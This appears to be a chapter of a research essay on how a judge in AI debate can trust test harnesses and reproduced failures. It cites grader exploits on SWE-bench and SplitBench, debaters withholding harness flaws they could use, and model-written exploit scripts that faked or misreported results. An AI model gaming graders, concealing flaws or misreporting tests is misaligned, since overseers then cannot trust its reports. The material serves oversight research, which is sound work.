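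A stronger barrier does not stop most attacks on grading. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the file that turned every SWE-bench result into a pass would also have worked in a microVM, because the benchmark let the agent's files run alongside the tests. Separating the grading program from the agent is not enough either if the barrier is weak. SplitBench separates them but uses containers on the same host, so an agent that exploited the kernel could still reach the expected answers.

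The most sensible arrangement for a debate is probably to use a new microVM for each run and keep the comparison program and the log on a second machine. The second machine never executes debaters' code and reads only short values in a fixed format. The extra hardware would add little to the expense of deciding which inputs are legal and building the disputed program.

### How the harness words its report

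A harness can run a test correctly and still mislead the judge through the text it prints. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. A search for documents from 1920 matched 4,772 of them, but the tool returned at most 20 and began its output "Found 20 document(s)". An AI model that checked an answer against this output could not detect the other 4,752.

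Jeffries wrote false answers for 30 such cases and asked three models whether the tool's output supported each one. With the tool's original wording, the models accepted the false answers in all 90 trials. They rejected them in all 90 when the wording stated the limits of the search, the full number of matches or the uncertainty of an estimate. The searches and answers were the same in both conditions, but the second wording included facts that the first left out, so the result concerns omissions and does not show that models respond to changes in phrasing alone.

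Asking a better question did not make up for missing facts. Jeffries had two models judge each of 46 false answers that agents had actually given.

| Question to the verifier | Accepted with the tool's output only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

For the leap-day test, "no failure found" is as uninformative as "Found 20 document(s)". The report should state that the library returned 28 February in ten runs, all with the clock at noon, and name the version of the time zone data used. A judge can then see that nobody tried 23:30. "Test failed" should become "the library returned 1 March, and the challenger's test expected 28 February", so the judge knows whose expectation it was.

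Clearer wording helped little in a fourth group of cases, where the tool gave a document's number and the false answer presented it as the number of a scanned page. Labels naming the numbering system reduced acceptances of the false answer from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30. A judge faces a similar task when it has to tell a library's hash from a container image's, or today's version from last month's. Software, rather than the model, should compare these identifiers and report whether they match.

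The judge should settle the wording before the debate and let both debaters object to it, because each has a reason to notice an omission that hurts its case.

### Harnesses against stronger models

Debaters that are more capable than their judge may also be better at breaking software than the people who built the harness. The argument for trusting the harness anyway is that skill matters less when an attacker has little to work with. For the task that turns "abcdef" into "ace", the adapter was about 300 lines of code and the grading program was 259, which is short enough for people to read closely. A harness that accepts only a date also gives even a highly skilled attacker very few options.

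But these few hundred lines depend on a kernel, a hypervisor and a processor that nobody on the judge's side has fully checked. OpenAI's agents found several unknown flaws in a commercial product within a few weeks. Houlamy and colleagues assume that the isolation software works, and they exclude leaks through hardware timing. Their attacker's failure to break SplitBench is encouraging, but a stronger model might succeed, and it could also try the attacks that these assumptions exclude.

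The judge can, with some caution, use AI models to look for weaknesses in the harness. In the SplitBench conversions, reviewing agents found security problems in 67 of 180 tasks. They also approved two faulty conversions, including one where a comment in the grading code gave away the expected answer. The debaters are less reliable inspectors because, although each would expose the other's tampering, either might keep quiet about a flaw it hopes to use. It would be better to reward models outside the debate for any flaw they report before it starts.

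The judge's trust in the harness should therefore depend on what the debaters may submit. If they can submit only dates and settings, and neither of them wrote the library, the judge can reasonably trust the result even if the debaters are much more capable than the harness's builders. If they can submit arbitrary programs, one report from one harness is weak evidence when a debater is good at finding unknown flaws. An attestation would help only a little, since it covers only the software the harness started with.

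The judge could run the package on a second harness with a different kernel, hypervisor and type of processor. An attack on one harness would probably fail on the other, and the conflicting reports would reveal it, although a capable attacker who knew about both could prepare for both. When the failing input is small and the code path short, the judge can instead trace the input by hand, as in the tree problem. This takes less work and confirms the failure without relying on any harness.

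## What a reproduced failure proves

Suppose the judge sets the clock to 23:30, uses current time zone data, and sees the library return 1 March in every run, on two harnesses that neither debater controls. The reruns establish that the test failed. The challenger will also want to conclude that the library is wrong and that the challenger's side of the debate is right, but the reruns don't establish either.

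The library could still be correct if its documentation specifies 1 March, or if the test misuses it. For example, the test might call an internal function directly with no time zone set. The public function that calculates renewals never calls it that way, so an error there would not affect any customer.

Even if the library is wrong, the challenger's thesis may not follow. If the thesis is that the library mishandles leap years, the judge can check this by trying an ordinary start date at the same two clock times.

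| Start date | Clock | Renewal date returned | Correct date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | 12:00 | 28 February 2025 | 28 February 2025 |
| 29 February 2024 | 23:30 | 1 March 2025 | 28 February 2025 |
| 10 January 2024 | 12:00 | 10 January 2025 | 10 January 2025 |
| 10 January 2024 | 23:30 | 11 January 2025 | 10 January 2025 |

The conversion to and from UTC causes this error too, because the country's new offset puts the renewal at 00:30 on 11 January. The same happens to any subscription that starts in the last hour of a day if the country changes its clocks before the renewal, whether or not a leap year is involved.

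The challenger has therefore found a real bug but explained it wrongly. It should win a debate about whether the library is correct, but not one about whether the library mishandles leap years. The January failure is also better evidence, because nobody can reasonably dispute that a yearly subscription from 10 January renews on 10 January.

### One counterexample against many passes

One legal input that produces a wrong output refutes the claim that a program is correct, but a search that finds no such input doesn't show that the program is correct on untried inputs.

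Random testing can easily miss a rare fault. If a library failed only on the 25 leap days among the 36,525 start dates from 2000 to 2099, a test of 1,000 random dates would miss all of them about half the time. An exhaustive search proves correctness only for the conditions it covers. Testing every date of the century at noon would not reveal the time zone bug, because the time of day is also an input. Covering every minute of each day would take 52.6 million runs per time zone.

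Skilled searchers also miss faults that are known to exist. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, gave six AI agent systems 132 applications, each with a known flaw in its rules about who may do what. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, found the flaw in 23.11% of its attempts, and the six together found 63 of the 132 flaws. If a judge thought a flaw was 50% likely, a failed search by an agent with that success rate should lower the estimate only to about 43%.

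The researchers hid the applications' names and other identifying details, and limited each attempt to 20 minutes and $5. On 20 of the flaws, restoring the identifying details raised the success rate from 21.25% to 40.83%, probably because the agents remembered published reports. A failed search may therefore mean even less when the program is new. Stronger models will find more flaws, but a judge would need to know how often a challenger finds them in similar programs before treating its failure to find any as evidence that the code is sound.

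This asymmetry applies to the claim that a program is correct. A single wrong date is only weak evidence in a debate about whether the library is more reliable than a rival.

### Chen's audit of reproduced security flaws

A counterexample refutes a claim only if it is valid. Chen tested 102 cases from an earlier project that had used a language model to reproduce known security flaws. Each case contained a script that built a vulnerable program and tried to trigger a flaw listed in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. The project had counted 71 cases as successes. Before running anything, Chen wrote down what each flaw should do, based on its official description. Chen then graded the evidence on four conditions.

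| Level | Condition | Cases that met it |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The run produces a signal, such as a crash or a success message | 34 of 87 runs |
| G2 | The signal matches the flaw's description | 23 of 34 |
| G3a | The signal is absent on a harmless input | 9 of 16 |
| G3b | The signal is absent on a fixed version | 10 of 30 |

Level E1, strict confirmation, requires G2 and both the harmless-input and fixed-version controls. Level E2 is for cases with no fixed version, and requires G2 and the harmless-input control. Level E3 covers everything less complete. Only two cases reached E1.

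The signal persisted on the fixed version in 20 of the 30 cases that Chen could judge. Four of the 30 came from an earlier pilot. In another three cases, the fixed version would not build. Chen tried the harmless-input control on 19 cases, but two had no meaningful harmless input and one would not build. In seven of the remaining 16, the control failed because the signal appeared on the harmless input too.

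A false reproduction can be convincing. OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypted connections, once had a flaw that let a malformed message crash a program. A script meant to reproduce this flaw made OpenSSL crash, which matched the description. But the script called one of OpenSSL's functions directly, with an empty value where the function needs a connection, and never sent a malformed message. A comment in the script read "simulate vulnerability". The crash was unrelated to the claimed flaw. When Chen ran the script on the fixed version, that crashed too, because no version of OpenSSL defines what should happen when the function is given an empty value.

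Other scripts reported their results wrongly. One treated a crash that its programmer had built in deliberately as a sign of the flaw, and so reported success on both the vulnerable and the fixed version. Another carried out a working attack on Log4j, a logging library, but reported failure because it checked for a marker file that nothing had created. Across the 30 cases, the signal was specific to the vulnerable version in six of the 17 where the script reported success (35%) and in four of the 13 where it did not (31%), so a report of success was almost worthless as evidence.

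No single condition would have been enough. Of the cases whose signals matched the flaw's description, two passed the fixed-version control but gave the same signal on harmless input, and three passed the harmless-input control but failed the fixed-version control. Another two cases passed both controls, but their signals did not match the description.

The figure of 20 out of 30 is not a general rate for reproduced failures. All the cases came from one project, and Chen calls the results exploratory. Some of the supposedly fixed versions may have lacked the fix because old package sources no longer supplied it. The project also had no opponent to object to its scripts. A defender would have had good reason to point out the comment in the OpenSSL script.

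### Four checks on a failing test

These mistakes suggest four checks that a judge should require before treating a reproduced failure as a fault in the program. The table applies them to the test of 29 February 2024 at 23:30.

| Check | What the judge looks for | What to conclude if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Legal input | The documentation allows this start date, and the test uses the public function | The library may have had no duty to handle the input |
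| Expectation from the specification | A passage that requires 28 February | The test may be wrong |
| Control on a fixed version | 28 February, with the clock still at 23:30 | The failure has another cause, or the fix does not work |
| Control on a harmless input | The right date for an ordinary start date, also at 23:30 | The failure is not specific to leap days |

The leap-day test fails the last check because the January date is also wrong at 23:30. In the OpenSSL case, a persistent signal meant that the reproduction was worthless, but here it shows that the explanation is wrong and the bug is wider. The judge therefore has to determine whether the control's output is correct before deciding what the failed check means.

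The controls also need a third outcome besides pass and fail, because otherwise a fixed version that never started would look like one that had passed. *P2Patch* (2026), which describes a system for repairing security flaws, classifies each proof as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and counts timeouts and failed builds as inconclusive. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) records an error as unknown if it occurs before the program reaches the test.

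### Legal inputs

Many crashes come from tests that break a library's rules. *MASFuzzer* (2026) describes a system that writes small programs to call a library's functions and search for crashes. The system found 43 distinct crashes in 12 libraries, and 27 came from misuse of the library. In 17 of those 27, the test had violated the documentation, for example by passing a buffer of the wrong size. According to *FuzzAgent* (2026), only 0.32% of the bugs reported by a leading tool of this kind were real.

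Illegal inputs can also make a testing method look much better than it is. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two language models write tests for programming contest problems. The researchers then altered the inputs and treated one accepted program's output as correct. The altered tests seemed to catch 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points more faulty programs than the originals. But when the researchers removed every test on which other accepted programs crashed or disagreed, the change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.2.

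Two reviewers then examined 300 of the disputed inputs. From this sample, the researchers estimate that 94.4% were illegal under the problem statement and 3.6% were legal. Most of the apparent faults therefore came from inputs that the programs never had to handle. ARBITER's judge system avoided this by checking every input against the problem's limits, but a library's documentation may not state its limits as precisely.

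Developers disagree about which inputs are legal. If a caller passes a null pointer (a reference to no data), libtiff's developers think it worthwhile for the library to guard against a crash, while libass's developers hold the caller responsible. The same test could expose a bug in libtiff but be the challenger's mistake in libass. The judge should ask the defender to list the legal inputs before the challenger chooses one, because a defender who sees the test first could declare its input illegal.

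The judge should also require the test to enter the program the way a user would. *Code-Augur* (2026), a system for finding security flaws, reports a flaw only if it can trigger that flaw from the program's outer boundary. This rule would have excluded the OpenSSL script. *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, instructs an agent to think of the most plausible innocent explanation for a suspected bug and then write a test that could confirm that explanation. For example, a challenger who suspects that the library checks start dates elsewhere should send the date in its test through that check.

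### Where the expected result comes from

Deciding whether an output is correct can be as hard as producing it. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that many systems have no easy check, so verifying an output means repeating the system's work by hand or reading the output closely.

Language models often get expected results wrong. Liang and colleagues looked at inputs on which every available accepted program gave the same output. On their 114 external problems, the weaker model predicted that output correctly in 27.8% of cases and the stronger one in 50.1%. These were small models, and a strong debater would do better, but it would also have a reason to choose an expected result that the program fails to produce.

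The defender's tests can err in the other direction, by passing when the code is wrong. Earlier studies cited in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) found that models tend to write tests that record what a program does instead of what it should do. When the code was faulty, the tests repeated its faults, and the share of faults they detected fell from 25% to about 14%. A model that wrote tests by running the scheduling library at 23:30 might record 1 March as the correct answer.

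Official tests can also be flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the benchmark, whose grader BenchJack later attacked. Experts had already screened its 500 problems to remove unfair ones. For the audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

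In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the task had not specified. One set of tests for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imported a function called `get_annotation`. The task did not mention that name, so a correct solution that used a different name failed before any test ran. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that was not part of the task. For example, a task for the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered three.

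The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that o3 often failed. Across the whole benchmark, at least about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were flawed. The share is high among the failures because an unfair test makes a problem harder to solve. A debate has the same selection effect, because a challenger who searches for a failing test will find unfair tests as well as real bugs.

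OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers found 249, so even careful reviewers disagree about which tests are fair.

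A judge should therefore ask for the passage in the specification that requires the expected date, wherever the test came from. If the specification does not cover 29 February, the judge should conclude that it is incomplete.

### What a fixed version can show

Comparison with a fixed version is most useful when the flaw doesn't cause a crash. One flaw that Yang, Xu and colleagues studied let an ordinary user of Graylog, a log-management program, create an access token for an administrator. The program gave the same successful reply as when users created tokens for themselves. Only the relation between the requester and the token's owner was wrong. The researchers based their check on an expert-reviewed specification of that relation, and confirmed that it detected the attack on the vulnerable version and did not trigger on the fixed version or during legitimate use.

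The fixed version should differ from the disputed one as little as possible. If the challenger compares last year's library with this year's, hundreds of changes could explain why one fails and the other passes. After a coding agent made two changes to pytest, a testing tool, none of four tests would start. Gao separated the changes and found that undoing one let all four tests run again, while undoing only the other did not help. For the scheduling library, the challenger could submit a version that changes only the time zone conversion.

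A test that fails on the original program and passes on the patched one may still not check the right thing. In another of Gao's cases, the task was to make a "flush" command in Django send waiting output on immediately. The official test wrote some text, gave the command, wrote more text, and checked whether any output had been sent on. One model's patch passed because it made every write send its output on, though it left the command broken. The original program failed the test and the official fix passed it, so the results were the same as they would have been for a correct patch.

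Gao showed that the patch was wrong by clearing the record just before the flush command, so that earlier writes could not satisfy the check. In a debate, this precaution matters most when the defender repairs the library and cites a passing test as proof. The judge can likewise ask which operation produced the result. *PoC-Gym* (2026) does this for attacks on Java programs by checking whether the run passed through the known location of the flaw.

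### When no fixed version exists

A newly discovered bug usually has no fixed version. Without one, a case can reach at most E2 under Chen's scheme, but a judge in a debate has other ways to strengthen the evidence.

The challenger can test its explanation of the bug by writing a small fix. If the library then returns 28 February, the result supports that explanation. The defender must be able to inspect the fix, because a line that returns 28 February for every late-February start date would pass without repairing the bug. Running the January test on the same fix would also expose such a line.

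Independent programs can also serve as a control. Liang and colleagues found that adding one more accepted program removed most of the false gain from illegal inputs. Agreement among programs is not proof, since they may share a bug or copy the same misreading of the specification. Disagreement also doesn't show which program is wrong. In the 18 disputed cases that both reviewers considered legal, the reviewers' own answers supported the first program in 13, another program in one, and neither clearly in four.

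The judge may not need to know the right answer if it knows how two answers should relate. Suppose that, according to the documentation, the renewal date depends only on the start date. If the library returns 28 February at noon and 1 March at 23:30 for the same start date, at least one result must be wrong, whichever date is right for a leap-day subscription. Engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It is probably the best control for the leap-day dispute, because it works even if the documentation doesn't specify the right date.

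If none of these is possible, the judge should conclude only that the library returns 1 March under the stated conditions and that the cause remains unproven.

### Vulnerable and exploitable

Security research distinguishes two things that a reproduced failure can prove. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) defines a proof of vulnerability as a test that shows a program breaking a security rule in isolation. A proof of exploitability has to show that an attacker gains a real ability, such as reading private files, against the whole system as people would install it.

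The system checks the second kind of proof with a challenge. For example, to test whether an attacker can read files, the checker hides a random secret in a file. It accepts the proof only if the proof returns that secret, so a crash or a printed claim of success is not enough.

In 50 widely used projects, the system found 17,574 suspicious places in the code and produced 1,212 proofs of vulnerability, but only 510 proofs of exploitability. The counts for the two kinds of proof differed most in operating systems and similar software. FreeBSD, an operating system, had 180 proofs of vulnerability and three of exploitability, and QEMU, which simulates whole computers, had 36 and none, but vLLM, which runs language models, had 56 and 49. Shakevsky and colleagues selected only 100 findings for human review, so these figures depend heavily on the quality of their checkers.

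The zero for QEMU does not show that its 36 flaws are harmless. An attack may have to exploit several flaws in sequence, the simulated environment may differ from a real one, or the model may refuse to write the attack. The paper states that a rejected proof shows only that this particular proof failed.

The distinction also applies outside security. If the challenger claims that the scheduling library has a bug, calling its public function with a start time of 23:30 is enough to show it. If the challenger claims that a company charges customers on the wrong day, the judge needs a run that starts with the company's sign-up form and ends with an invoice. The form might always record noon as the start time, and then the bug would never affect when customers are charged.

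### Fact checks that helped the dishonest side

A judge can also confirm a true fact and draw the wrong conclusion from it. A 2026 experiment measured this with 106 questions about three invented worlds. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both debaters could read a description of the world. The judge could not read it, but could ask a checker, another copy of the model, whether the description supported a particular statement. The checker was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Each question was debated three times, for a total of 318 debates, and the table shows the share that the dishonest debater won.

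| Checks allowed | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

The stronger judge was wrong more than four times as often with one or two checks as with none. The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them. In about 60% of the stronger judge's cases, the checker had rejected a statement by the honest debater that was true or nearly true. In one case, the judge asked whether a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anybody disputed it, so the checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no".

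In about 80% of its cases, the weaker judge made a different mistake. It asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and took this as support for the wrong answer.

The result with 20 checks is encouraging but weak. Having no wrong verdicts in 39 debates is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, above the 5.3% measured with five checks. The experiment also used old, fairly small models, and its checker made mistakes that a program comparing two dates would not make. Better checking should reduce the first problem but would not prevent the second, because the irrelevant statements were true.

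Holland and colleagues similarly argue that an overseer can verify the right proposition and still adopt a debater's interpretation of it. In the leap-day debate, the challenger could ask the harness to confirm that the library returned 1 March, that the hash matches and that the clock was at 23:30. The judge would see all three confirmed, though none concerns leap years.

Before each run, the judge can therefore require the debater requesting it to state what each possible result would imply for the thesis, and ask whether the opponent agrees. If the defender replies that testing 1 March at 23:30 would reveal a time zone bug, that reply shows what the debaters actually disagree about, and the judge should use the next run to test 10 January.
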